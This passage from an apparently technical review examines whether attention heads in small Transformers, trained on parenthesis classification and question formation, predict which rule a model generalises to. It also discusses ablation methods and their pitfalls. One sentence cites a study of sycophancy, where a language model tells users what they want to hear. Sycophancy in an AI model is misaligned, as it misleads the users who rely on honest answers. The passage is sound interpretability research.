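- all two-layer models
- all three-layer models
- two- and three-layer models with non-zero weight decay
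- three-layer models with a weight decay of 0.001

The first three sets mix models with different settings, so weight decay or depth could still explain part of the difference. Only the last set holds both fixed, so just one of the six combinations with two or three layers is listed separately.

The groups may be too small to detect a difference, since each combination has only 30 models. Suppose a model with a hierarchical head has a 73% chance of being more accurate than a model without one. If 15 of the 30 models have the head, the p-value is about 0.03, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If only five have it, the p-value rises to about 0.11.

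The direction of the difference is more convincing than the significance tests. Li and colleagues looked at the five deeper combinations in which some models score above 50% and others below. In all five, at least three quarters of the models with a hierarchical head matched or exceeded the median accuracy of the models without one. If the heads were unrelated to the rule, the models with heads would have the higher median in all five combinations only about one time in 32.

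Li and colleagues argue that comparisons like these may understate the importance of the heads. Some settings may lead to NESTED because they let a model learn to track the nesting. A second layer, for example, lets a head single out violation tokens. If depth leads to NESTED through the same computation that produces the heads, then holding depth fixed removes part of the real connection between the heads and NESTED. This is a reasonable point about why models follow the rule, but for a developer who already knows the depth, the heads are useful only if they provide further information.

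### What a precision of 0.96 is worth

The precision of 0.96 has to be judged against the base rate, the share of the 180 deeper models that follow NESTED. Li and colleagues do not give this figure.

Their other results only set wide limits on the base rate, counting a model as following NESTED if it rejects more than half of the OOD strings. At least 22 models (20 with three layers and two with two) fall well short of that, so the base rate is at most 88%. It is at least 24%, because all 30 two-layer models with a weight decay of 0.01 meet the criterion, as do at least 13 three-layer models. The true figure is probably well above 24%, since most of the other two-layer models also come close to NESTED.

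The table shows what the reported precision and recall would mean at three possible base rates.

| Assumed base rate | Errors if one always predicts NESTED | Errors among models with a hierarchical head | Share of non-NESTED models that have a head | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4% | 3% | 0.83 |
| 70% | 30% | 4% | 7% | 0.81 |
| 88% | 12% | 4% | 20% | 0.74 |

If the base rate were 50%, finding a hierarchical head would be very informative. If it were 88%, finding one would reduce the risk of error from 12% to 4%, and one in five of the models that follow another rule would also have such a head. Li and colleagues have released the weights of all 270 models and their test data, so other researchers can work out the actual rate.

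### A predictor that ignores violation tokens

The random forest knows nothing about nesting. Li and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 ID strings and calculated five statistics for its heads. Four describe the attention from the end marker:

- the centre of mass, which is the average position weighted by attention
- the total weight on the last tenth of the sequence
- the largest single weight
- the weight on the end marker itself

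The fifth statistic is the weight each position gives to itself, averaged over the sequence. The forest receives the highest, average and lowest value of each statistic across the model's heads, for a total of 15 numbers.

In the string `()))`, the third and fourth symbols are violation tokens. If a head gives the four symbols weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, the centre of mass is 3.1 and the largest weight is 0.4 (ignoring the special tokens). The same weights on `(()(`, which has no violation tokens, give the same two values. The statistics therefore measure where a head attends and how sharply, but not whether it distinguishes violation tokens from other symbols.

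Even so, the forest scored slightly higher than the hierarchical-head rule in both versions of the test, but the differences (0.03 and 0.02) are too small to show that it is better. The forest also had an advantage, because it learned from the OOD behaviour of the models used for fitting, while the head rule has a fixed threshold and can only answer yes or no. Still, the result shows that attention can predict a model's rule roughly as well without anyone interpreting the attention as hierarchical.

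The forest may be detecting the same heads indirectly. A head that singles out violation tokens has to weight positions unequally, which affects its largest weight and often its centre of mass. Or the forest may rely on something unrelated to nesting, such as how sharply a model's heads focus in general. Researchers could check this by testing the forest only on models without hierarchical heads. If it could still predict which of those models follow NESTED, it would have to be using some other signal.

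A developer who only wants a forecast may not care which explanation is right, but the answer matters much more to the claim that researchers can predict a model's behaviour because they understand the model. Li and colleagues reasoned from the NESTED rule to violation tokens and from there to a kind of head, and their prediction succeeded. That success is weaker evidence for their reasoning if 15 numbers that ignore violation tokens predict just as well. Li and colleagues describe the heads as a readable example of a broader signal inside the models. One practical advantage of the head rule is that researchers can apply it without first fitting it to models whose OOD behaviour is known.

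### Choosing a pattern when the rules are known

Researchers who know the candidate rules can choose among many patterns to look for. Li and colleagues examined attention from the end marker, required a consistent pattern on 80% of the relevant strings, counted a model if even one head qualified, and included both kinds of hierarchical head. These choices are all defensible, but other defensible choices were available.

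The last choice matters most. Only violation-detecting heads seem suited to the NESTED rule, and just 17% or so of the models with hierarchical heads have one. Assuming these heads predict NESTED about as well as sign-matching heads do, recall would have fallen from 0.68 to about 0.12 if Li and colleagues had counted only them. Precision would have been nearly as high, but the forecast would have missed most of the models that follow NESTED.

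The held-out test does not remove this problem. The 2025 version of the study already used the 80% threshold on a population of 270 models, and the held-out test came later. The test models were therefore not used to fit the predictors, but they were already familiar to the researchers who had defined the heads. The random forest performs similarly using statistics that do not depend on either rule, which makes it somewhat less likely that the link between attention and NESTED is just a product of how Li and colleagues defined the heads.

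A stricter test would be easy to run because the models are tiny. Researchers could fix every threshold, train new classifiers with an untried weight decay, and publish a prediction for each classifier before testing any of them on OOD strings.

### Earlier measures that mostly tracked depth

Researchers faced the same confound when predicting ordinary generalisation. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 possible predictors of the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error rates on new images and on its training images. The new images were ID, so this task differs from predicting a rule on OOD strings. They trained a network with every combination of three values for each of seven training settings, including depth, width and weight decay, which made 2,187 networks.

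"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" first uses Kendall's τ to calculate how well each measure's ranking of the networks agrees with their ranking by generalisation gap. It then calculates τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averages the results over the seven settings. To show why this matters, it gives the example of an imaginary measure that captures depth perfectly but is random for networks of the same depth. This measure would have a τ of 0.362 across all the networks, but an average of only 0.11 when the settings are varied separately.

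Some real measures behaved similarly. One, based on how much each layer can stretch its input, had a τ of −0.537, which is a strong correlation but in the opposite direction from what theory suggested. Jiang and colleagues then calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much information the measure gave about which of two networks would generalise better once one of the settings was known. The result was 0.08 when that setting was depth and between 0.20 and 0.28 when it was any of the others, so most of the measure's predictive power came from depth.

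Other measures passed the test, and the best were based on sharpness, which is how easily small changes to a network's weights raise its training error. One had a τ of 0.48 across the population and an average of 0.52 when the settings varied separately. So a correlation with generalisation can remain after controlling for training settings, as it partly does for the attention patterns in the parenthesis models.

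Li and colleagues' parenthesis population has an advantage for this purpose because it includes 15 models with the same settings, which differ only in their seeds. Jiang and colleagues could not compare networks with all seven settings the same, because their main analysis had only one network for each combination. They calculated τ for one setting at a time, with the other six held fixed. To limit computation, they held at most two settings fixed when they calculated how much a measure revealed.

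Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to judging generalisation measures by their average performance. They took pairs of training configurations that differed in a single setting, trained ten networks for each configuration, and checked whether a measure correctly predicted which configuration would generalise better. Each of the 24 measures was wrong for every seed on at least one pair. Most measures did well when only the amount of training data changed, but many failed in most cases when depth changed.

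Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst result among the cases it is meant to cover. By that standard, an average AUROC of 0.73 over six combinations is not enough, because five combinations at 0.80 and one at 0.38 would give the same average. In the last one, the heads would tend to predict the wrong rule. The consistent medians make such a reversal unlikely in five of the combinations. Separate scores for all six would be more useful than their mean and standard deviation.

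### When a few test examples are cheaper

Testing a model on a few labelled OOD examples, like knowing its training settings, takes less work than inspecting the model. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, asked whether explanations of a model's outputs predict its OOD accuracy better than a test on ten such examples. They used attributions, which score how much each word contributed to an output, and computed them with methods designed for that purpose, such as LIME and SHAP, rather than from attention weights.

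In three of Singhal and colleagues' tests, every positive training sentence had both a grammatical feature, such as an irregular past-tense verb, and the word "the", so a model could learn to rely on either. The other tests used HANS and the PAWS dataset, whose sentence pairs show how swapping words can change the meaning. For each test, they combined the attributions into a score for how strongly a model relied on a suspected shortcut, then used the scores to predict which of two models would have higher OOD accuracy.

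| OOD test | Correct rankings from accuracy on ten examples | Correct rankings from the best attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular past-tense verbs | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| Main verbs ending in -ing | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| Adjectives | 89.9% | 93.5% |
| PAWS | 88.7% | 91.4% |
| HANS, shared word sequences | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| HANS, shared clauses | 81.6% | 87.1% |

Attributions did better every time, but usually by only a few percentage points. The comparison also favours them, because the table gives the best score for each test and a developer would not know in advance which score to use. On PAWS and HANS, scores that did not target a specific shortcut ranked between 50% and 75% of pairs correctly, well below simple accuracy.

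Attributions helped most when two models were nearly equal. In one case, the models had OOD accuracies of 95% and 98%. An attribution score ranked them correctly every time, while accuracy on ten examples did so only 58% of the time, because models this accurate often get the same number right.

These models had the same architecture and differed mainly in how much OOD data Singhal and colleagues had added to their training. Comparisons between architectures were much less reliable. On PAWS, one score identified the better model in 99.6% of samples for two pairs and in none for two others. Singhal and colleagues conclude that such scores detect real differences between models, but that these differences do not always correspond to better or worse OOD performance. Architecture, like depth in the parenthesis models, can change what researchers observe inside a model for reasons that have little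 to do with how well it generalises.

Ten OOD strings would usually be enough to tell which rule a parenthesis classifier follows. A model with 90% OOD accuracy would reject at least six of the ten 99.8% of the time, while a model that strictly follows EQUAL-COUNT would accept them all. The researchers already need OOD strings to test the models used to train the random forest and the regression, so they could run the same strings on the remaining models with almost no extra work.

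Attention patterns could save work if OOD examples were hard to produce or experts needed a long time to judge the answers. A developer could check on a few models that a pattern predicts the behaviour, then use it to screen the rest. Singhal and colleagues suggest a similar use for attribution scores that have already ranked some models well on the same task. Hierarchical heads have an AUROC of about 0.73 among models with the same settings, which could help a developer decide which models to test first but is too low to justify leaving any untested.

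## Whether a predictive attention pattern has to cause the behaviour

An attention pattern can predict a behaviour without causing it, or even while working against it. People who have just taken a fever-reducing drug are more likely than others to have a fever, although the drug lowers it. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that parenthesis models with sign-matching heads tend to follow NESTED, but disabling those heads' attention patterns makes the models follow it more closely. But this result depends on classifying heads by their attention on OOD strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have. When Li and colleagues classified heads on ID strings instead, disabling the attention patterns tended to make models follow NESTED less closely, whichever kind of head they had.

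### Three ways to disable an attention pattern

Uniform-attention ablation makes a head give equal weight to every position it can draw on. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which applies the method to a different problem, defines the new weights as follows, counting positions from zero:

A(i, j) = 1/(i + 1) if j ≤ i, and 0 otherwise

The string `())(` has six tokens: a start token, four parentheses and an end marker. The end marker is at position 5, counting from 0, and gives each token a weight of 1/6. A head that had put most of its weight on the third parenthesis now gives it the same weight as every other token. The value vectors and the feed-forward networks stay the same.

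Li and colleagues flattened every head in a model at once. Some models have no hierarchical heads and others have several, so disabling only those heads would have meant a different intervention for each model. But flattening every head also affects heads that are not hierarchical, including first-layer heads that may supply the counts later heads need. If accuracy changes, some attention pattern in the model must have mattered, but not necessarily a hierarchical one.

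Single-head ablation flattens only one head at a time. It identifies the head more precisely, but it can underestimate a head's effect if another head can compensate. With this method, Li and colleagues found effects in the same directions as before, but weaker. Their graph of these results includes only the head with the largest effect in each model, so it doesn't show how much a typical head matters.

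Mean ablation replaces a head's pattern with its average pattern over a set of strings, here the OOD test set. This keeps attention that doesn't depend on the string, such as always attending to the last symbol, but removes the head's response to the particular string. It may not remove all information about violations, because about 55% of the OOD strings begin with a closing parenthesis, which is a violation token in that position. A violation-detecting head's average pattern could therefore still favour the first symbol.

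Any of these methods can also disrupt a model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that ablation can increase activations in deep models to four or five times their normal size. Flattening is probably gentler than setting a head's output to zero, because the head still produces an average of actual value vectors, but later layers may never have received that average.

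Programming errors can matter as much as the choice of method. Juli Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found code that was meant to zero one head but instead zeroed part of the layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads. On a copying task in the language model GPT-2 small, the effects measured with this code correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. Changing the attention weights directly avoids this error because the heads have not yet been mixed at that stage.

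### Heads that accompany a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues first classified the heads by their attention on OOD strings. Flattening attention lowered OOD accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if those heads help the model find violations, but raised it in models with sign-matching heads. The two kinds of head are associated with NESTED about equally strongly. Mean ablation and single-head ablation showed the same contrast.

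An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose models with a sign-matching head average 75% OOD accuracy, models without one average 40%, and flattening attention raises the first group's accuracy to 85%. Comparing the groups shows that the head is associated with NESTED, while the ablation shows that the models with the head would follow the rule better without their attention patterns. The two groups also differ in other ways, and these differences can outweigh the harm the head does.

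Wen and colleagues proved that uniform attention is enough to check nesting, so a flattened model can still follow NESTED. The improvement suggests that information about violations reaches the output by another route, and that sign-matching attention interferes with it.

### The result depends on where the heads are classified

A forecaster has to classify heads on ID strings, and for heads classified this way the contrast disappears.

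| Strings used to classify heads | Ablation in models with violation-detecting heads | Ablation in models with sign-matching heads |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | lowers OOD accuracy | raises OOD accuracy |
| ID | tends to lower OOD accuracy | tends to lower OOD accuracy |

One reason is that heads do not always keep their roles. Li and colleagues found that 77% of the heads that are hierarchical on ID strings remain so on OOD strings. Of the heads that are sign-matching on ID strings, 25% become violation-detecting on OOD strings. They saw no heads change in the opposite direction.

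Role changes may not explain the whole difference. If sign-matching heads stop being hierarchical about as often as hierarchical heads in general, then 25% of them become violation-detecting, 23% lose their hierarchical pattern and 52% remain sign-matching. If only a quarter switch, one might still expect ablation to raise accuracy in many of these models. Perhaps the heads that switch have larger effects, or other heads in the same models matter more.

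The labels also mean slightly different things on the two sets of strings. On ID strings, a sign-matching head has to favour violation tokens in some strings and non-violation tokens in others. Every OOD string ends with equal counts, so any head that consistently favours non-violation tokens there counts as sign-matching. A head could therefore get that label on OOD strings without matching signs on ID strings.

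A simple, hypothetical head shows how a role can change. Let d(j) be the running difference o(j) − c(j) at symbol j, and let d(n) be its value at the end of the string. Suppose the head's score for each symbol is

score(j) = (d(n) + b) × d(j)

where b is a small constant that training has left at either 0.5 or −0.5. The query at the end marker holds d(n) + b, and each symbol's key holds d(j).

| String | d(n) | Score if b = 0.5 | Favours | Score if b = −0.5 | Favours |
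|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` (ID) | −2 | −1.5 × d(j) | violations | −2.5 × d(j) | violations |
| `())(((` (ID) | 2 | 2.5 × d(j) | other tokens | 1.5 × d(j) | other tokens |
| `())(` (OOD) | 0 | 0.5 × d(j) | other tokens | −0.5 × d(j) | violations |

An ID string that contains violations always has unequal counts, so d(n) outweighs b and both versions of the head match signs. On OOD strings d(n) is always zero, so b alone decides what the head favours. In this example, two heads with the same label on ID strings can therefore have opposite effects on OOD strings, though there is no evidence that the real heads work this way.

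It also suggests a better measurement. In the example, b affects how sharply the head separates the tokens. When b is 0.5, the separation is stronger on strings with two extra opening parentheses than on strings with two extra closing ones, and when b is −0.5, the reverse is true. Researchers could look for such a difference in the ID attention weights, which the yes-or-no label for sign-matching heads doesn't record.

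The dependence on OOD labels considerably weakens the claim that an attention pattern can predict a rule it suppresses. To label a head on OOD strings, researchers have to run the model on those strings, and they could read its answers instead. OOD labels are also worse predictors than ID labels. Having at least one head labelled hierarchical on OOD strings predicts that a model follows NESTED with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.53, compared with 0.96 and 0.68 for ID labels.

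The evidence still supports the more limited claim that a correlation across models does not show what a head does inside any one of them, because some heads are associated with NESTED while apparently working against it. The forecast also succeeded without anyone knowing which sign-matching heads would change roles. To show that ID patterns can predict a rule they suppress, Li and colleagues would have to report the ablation results separately for heads that match signs on both ID and OOD strings.

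### Why ablation hardly affects familiar strings

Flattening every head lowers ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average. In Li and colleagues' breakdown by type of hierarchical head, the median effect was around 10 of the 1,000 ID test strings and the largest was 77. The effects on ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Someone who tested the heads only on familiar strings would probably conclude that they did not matter.

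Li and colleagues suggest that models contain backup circuits that compensate for an ablation on ID strings but become unreliable on OOD strings. This is possible, but flattening every head also flattens any backup head, so whatever compensates must work with uniform attention. A simpler explanation is that the hierarchical patterns contributed little on ID strings, since a uniform average is enough to compare the counts.

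Measuring the effects of ablation by accuracy may also hide part of the relationship. Juli Huang points out that when a model is nearly always right, an ablation can greatly reduce its confidence without changing its answers. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, yet disabling some heads clearly lowered the probability of the correct word. The parenthesis models all exceed 99% accuracy on ID strings, so measuring the change in the probability of the right answer might reveal larger effects on those strings and a stronger correlation with the OOD effects.

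Li and colleagues are right that a negative ablation result on familiar data is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, because the model may use the mechanism only when simpler evidence, such as unequal counts, doesn't determine the answer.

### A rule that shows only on unfamiliar strings

Some one-layer models classify OOD strings by their first symbol, a rule Li and colleagues call FIRST-SYMBOL. They count 18 such models (more than the 12 mentioned earlier), all among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. These models' OOD accuracy matches the share of OOD strings that begin with a closing parenthesis, about 55%.

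The same models can't be using FIRST-SYMBOL alone on ID strings. Half of the training strings that a model should reject begin with an opening parenthesis. The rule would accept them all and score 75% overall, but these models score above 99%. Li and colleagues propose that FIRST-SYMBOL comes from a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that was useful early in training and that the model later learned to suppress on ID data but not on OOD data.

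Li and colleagues' evidence comes partly from following models through training. Most one-layer models seem to go through a FIRST-SYMBOL phase, including many that end up following EQUAL-COUNT. The researchers inferred these phases mainly from OOD accuracies close to 55%, because they could check the models' answers to individual strings only at five saved checkpoints. At those checkpoints, one-layer models with an accuracy between 54% and 56% almost always judged by the first symbol. Two- and three-layer models also passed through this range, but the checkpoints showed that they were not using FIRST-SYMBOL, so an accuracy near 55% is not enough to identify the rule.

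The other evidence comes from weight decay. Every one-layer model trained with it ends up following EQUAL-COUNT, as expected if weight decay gradually removes a circuit the model no longer needs. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because weight decay also changes other parts of the network. Li and colleagues did not locate the circuit in a trained model and remove it to see whether the model switched to EQUAL-COUNT.

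A model could also combine the two rules without switching between them. Let f be 1 if a string begins with an opening parenthesis and −1 if it begins with a closing one. The model could then accept a string if f − 2|d(n)| is positive.

| String | f | \|d(n)\| | f − 2\|d(n)\| | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` (ID) | 1 | 0 | 1 | accept |
| `()))` (ID) | 1 | 2 | −3 | reject |
| `)))(` (ID) | −1 | 2 | −5 | reject |
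| `())(` (OOD) | 1 | 0 | 1 | accept |
| `)()(` (OOD) | −1 | 0 | −1 | reject |

This model gets every ID string right because any difference in the counts outweighs the first symbol. On OOD strings the counts are equal, so the first symbol determines the output. Training never penalises this small effect of the first symbol, since every ID string with equal counts begins with an opening parenthesis. The effect could be left over from an earlier phase, but the final behaviour alone does not show that the model suppresses anything.

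The distinction affects what researchers could forecast from ID data. In the example, the model rejects `)))(` more strongly than `()))`, although both have one opening and three closing parentheses. A forecaster could discover this by comparing the model's confidence on such pairs. FIRST-SYMBOL is not detectable from ID accuracy, but it may be detectable from the output probabilities or from the attention from the end marker to the first symbol.

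The circuit is much harder to find if it is completely inactive on ID strings. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a fully dormant component can match an irrelevant one in its activation, in how strongly the output depends on it, and in the effect of ablating it. The two components differ only once something else in the network changes. The proof concerns components that become active when researchers remove another part, but unfamiliar input could have a similar effect, and no forecast based on these ID measurements could then distinguish a dormant component from an irrelevant one.

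One-layer models have no hierarchical heads, so looking for these heads would not help a forecaster identify FIRST-SYMBOL. Their absence would lead the forecaster to correctly expect a rule other than NESTED, but it would not distinguish the 18 models from those that follow EQUAL-COUNT.

### Components whose role depends on the data

Research since 2025 on other models also shows that an intervention's results can depend strongly on the data. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a Transformer that makes predictions from tables. Among the heads numbered 2 in each layer, ablating the one in the first layer had the largest effect on one dataset, while ablating the one in layer 16 had the largest effect on another. The two effects were almost the same size. Another first-layer head attended just as selectively, but ablating it had hardly any effect. According to the paper, two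 datasets cannot establish a general pattern.

Whole circuits can also be specific to the data used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on different variants of a task can share few connections, and that a circuit found on one variant may reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared circuits for indirect object identification with the full GPT-2 small model. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Researchers had validated these circuits by ablating the rest of the model, but the circuits still left out much of what produces its errors.

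A head can pass causal tests on two kinds of data and still be a poor predictor of how a model generalises. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) examines small Transformers that can learn either a shortcut or the true rule. It calls a head robust if ablating it lowers accuracy both where the shortcut works and where it fails, and if copying its activity between the two kinds of data transfers performance. In one set of 30 one-layer models with two heads, nine developed a robust head but only one of the 30 generalised, so at most one in nine models with a robust head followed the true rule. By comparison, hierarchical heads in the parenthesis models had a precision of 0.96. The tasks and models differ, so these figures do not show that correlational features are generally better predictors.

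Features that predict behaviour without causing it are also common within single models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares the features used by a linear classifier trained on a model's internal state with those that determine the model's output. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating features used only by the classifier changed none of the model's top predictions, while ablating those used only for the output changed all of them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a weaker separation when models judged whether statements were true. The features shared by the classifier and the model affected the output most.

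Huang and colleagues found that causal features are more robust predictors when the data change. But this result is an average across features, so a feature that has no effect on the output could still be a reliable predictor.

### How a head could predict a rule without causing it

Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads are either side effects of learning NESTED or heads that malfunction on out-of-distribution data. They reject the idea that these heads are vestigial, because weight decay makes them more common. Other explanations are possible, and several could be true together, since some explain why the heads accompany NESTED and others explain the effect of ablation.

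A common cause would explain the correlation. The information about violations that shapes a hierarchical head's attention could also reach the output by another route, so the model might be able to reject the string without that head. *Representations in Motion* (2026) similarly infers that the rotation of language models' internal vectors and the models' behaviour have a common cause, rather than one producing the other. Changing a few middle-layer heads affected both the rotation and the models' answers, while changing randomly chosen heads affected neither.

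*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. One attention head redirected its attention more than any other when the model became sycophantic, but intervening on that head did not affect the behaviour. The paper concludes that earlier parts of the network had already set the sycophantic state, and that the head's shift in attention was a consequence of that state.

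Training might also push a model towards NESTED first and then produce sign-matching heads as a by-product, much as calcium makes bones white although the whiteness isn't useful. The link between the heads and the rule would then lie in the training process, and the heads may no longer have anything to do with how the model applies the rule. This differs slightly from a common cause, where both depend on the same information in the finished model.

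Backup circuits would explain why ablating a useful head sometimes has little effect. In GPT-2 small, three heads normally help output the correct name in indirect object identification. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three reduces the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. In the parenthesis models, a backup could hide a hierarchical head's contribution, but it can't easily explain why removing a head would improve accuracy.

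The improvement could occur because the head helps on ID strings but does harm on unfamiliar ones, even though its weights are unchanged. On ID strings, attending to tokens whose running difference has the same sign as the final difference might make unequal counts easier to detect. On a string like `())(`, the final difference is zero, and the head may instead attend to the tokens that look properly nested. This would give the model evidence for accepting a string that NESTED rejects.

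Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer another explanation for components that work against an answer. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry more than half of the signal for the answer, and Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of that signal instead of just removing it. They describe a later component's contribution to the correct answer as

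E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The constant γ measures how strongly the component responds to the signal, and "own" is the component's contribution without the signal. If own is 0.1 and γ is −0.4, the component lowers the correct answer's score by 0.3 in the normal model, raises it by 0.1 when the signal is absent and raises it by 0.5 when the signal is reversed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. Of 81 components they examined, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal.

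A counterweight opposes an answer more strongly when the signal for that answer is stronger. If sign-matching heads are counterweights to a violation signal, they would be most noticeable in models that compute violations clearly, and those models would also tend to follow NESTED. This would explain both the correlation and the effect of ablation. But Ahmad and colleagues studied individual models, and nobody has tested whether models with stronger signals develop stronger counterweights.

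Counterweights and backups can occur in the same network. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten heads that retrieve information were removed from Pythia-410M, one after another. As more were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, while heads that had been suppressing copied text almost stopped doing so. A model's recovery after ablation can therefore come partly from stronger backup responses and partly from weaker suppression.

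### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could begin with heads that match signs on both ID and OOD strings, because these give the clearest test of whether a pattern that suppresses the rule can be used in a forecast. They would first have to find where the first layer stores information about violations, for example with the swaps that Huang and colleagues use. They could then change that information, the head, or the training data, and compare the results.

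| Explanation | Effect of flattening the head on OOD strings | Further test and expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | little change | removing the violation signal removes both the head's pattern and the model's ability to reject |
| By-product of learning | little change | the head appears only after the model has begun to follow NESTED |
| Backup circuit | little change | flattening the head has a much larger effect once the backup is gone |
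| Malfunction | accuracy rises | flattening the head makes the model less confident of correct answers on ID strings |
| Counterweight | accuracy rises | the head's opposition shrinks steadily as the violation signal weakens |

Researchers could test for a backup with Gong and colleagues' method, which measures the effect of ablating a component before and after removing the main circuit. The components whose effects grow most are likely backups. In GPT-2 small, ranking components by this increase identified the eight known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

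Weakening the violation signal in small steps would help distinguish a backup from a counterweight. A backup should do little until the signal falls below some level and then become active, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. Removing the signal completely can't show this difference because it tests only one level of weakening.

Using values that the network produces naturally would be better. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested a feature of a language model that seemed to control when the model declined to answer questions about unfamiliar names. Pushing the feature to extreme values had a strong effect, but copying its natural value from one prompt into another had little. The paper also proposes editing an earlier part of the network and then restoring only the feature. In a parenthesis model, researchers could remove the violation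 signal and restore only the head's original output. If the model rejected `())(` again, the head would be carrying the information that NESTED requires. If it still accepted the string, the information would have to reach the output some other way.

Changing the training data would show whether the heads and the rule can develop separately. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, have done the first part of this experiment with Li and colleagues' task. They looked for ID strings that place different demands on models following NESTED and models following EQUAL-COUNT. They added more of these strings to the training data and trained 100 models on each version, all with three layers, four heads per layer and a weight decay of 0.001.

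| Training data | Example of an added string | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 31.0% |
| "Almost nested" strings added | `(())))` | 0.4% |
| "Almost equal" strings added | `))()((((` | 49.7% |

Both rules reject all the added strings, so the training data still did not distinguish between them. Yet adding "almost nested" strings led all 100 models to follow EQUAL-COUNT, and adding "almost equal" strings made NESTED more common. Wang and Murfet had predicted both shifts from a measure of how tightly the training data constrain a model's weights, though the measure did not change as they expected for the "almost equal" strings.

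They did not report how common hierarchical heads were in these models, but if the forecast is right, the heads should be rare in the models trained with "almost nested" strings and more common in those trained with "almost equal" ones. If the heads were still present in the 100 models that follow EQUAL-COUNT, they could not be just a by-product of learning NESTED, and the forecast would fail on the new training data. If the heads were absent, a by-product and a common cause would both remain possible explanations, because the new strings might also have stopped the models from computing violations.

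Researchers could then try to block the heads by training new models with uniform attention at the end marker. If NESTED remained about as common, models would not need hierarchical heads at the end marker to learn the rule. If it became rarer, the heads might matter during training, even though some of them do harm in the finished model. Ablating the heads after training can't detect such a role. Li and colleagues' saved checkpoints could give a first hint by showing whether the heads usually appear before or after a model starts to reject improperly nested strings. However, five checkpoints per model may be too few to establish the order.

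## Whether the link holds in other tasks and in larger models

In a second task, turning English statements into questions, attention patterns again help predict which rule a model follows, but the predictions are only a little better than assuming that every model follows the more common rule. Research on larger language models has mostly tested parts of the idea separately, such as whether an attention pattern persists on unfamiliar inputs, or whether internal signals of any kind help people predict behaviour.

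### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues took their second task from earlier research on how networks learn grammar. A model reads a statement followed by a marker that signals a question, then turns the statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. It can follow the linear rule and move the first auxiliary in the statement, or follow the hierarchical rule, as English speakers do, and move the auxiliary of the main clause.

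| Data | Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | My dog does like the ravens that do dance. | Does my dog like the ravens that do dance? | Does my dog like the ravens that do dance? |
| OOD | My dog who doesn't sing does dance. | Doesn't my dog who sing does dance? | Does my dog who doesn't sing dance? |

In the ID statements, the main clause's auxiliary always comes first, so the two rules give the same question. In the OOD statements, another clause with its own auxiliary comes before the main auxiliary. Li and colleagues measure OOD accuracy as the average probability a model gives the main auxiliary as the first word of the question.

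They analysed 79 models, trained by the procedure in *Sometimes I Am a Tree* (Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis, 2025). Each model has six layers with eight heads per layer and about 19 million parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest parenthesis classifier. All of them are perfect on ID statements. On OOD statements, the models form a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy cluster, which fits Qin and colleagues' earlier claim that a model either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between.

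The second study's models differ essentially only in their random seeds, so depth and weight decay can't produce a correlation between attention and behaviour. They could have done so when Li and colleagues pooled their parenthesis classifiers. The second study is the cleaner test in this respect, but it is smaller.

### How much the head adds to the base rate

Li and colleagues looked at attention from the marker, the last token before the model begins its question. They call a head "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" if it gives more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of the ID statements. A model counts as having the pattern if at least one of the 24 heads in its first three layers qualifies. The 59 models with the pattern tended to have higher OOD accuracy than the 20 without it (p = 0.0069 in a one-sided Mann–Whitney test).

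The head predicts whether a model's OOD accuracy will exceed 50% with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. The paper doesn't report the base rate, but it can be worked out because only one set of whole numbers fits these figures. A precision of 0.76 means that 45 of the 59 models predicted to exceed 50% follow the hierarchical rule. Those 45 are 85% of all the hierarchical models, so there are 53 in total.

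| | OOD accuracy above 50% | OOD accuracy of 50% or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the head | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Without the head | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 53 | 26 | 79 |

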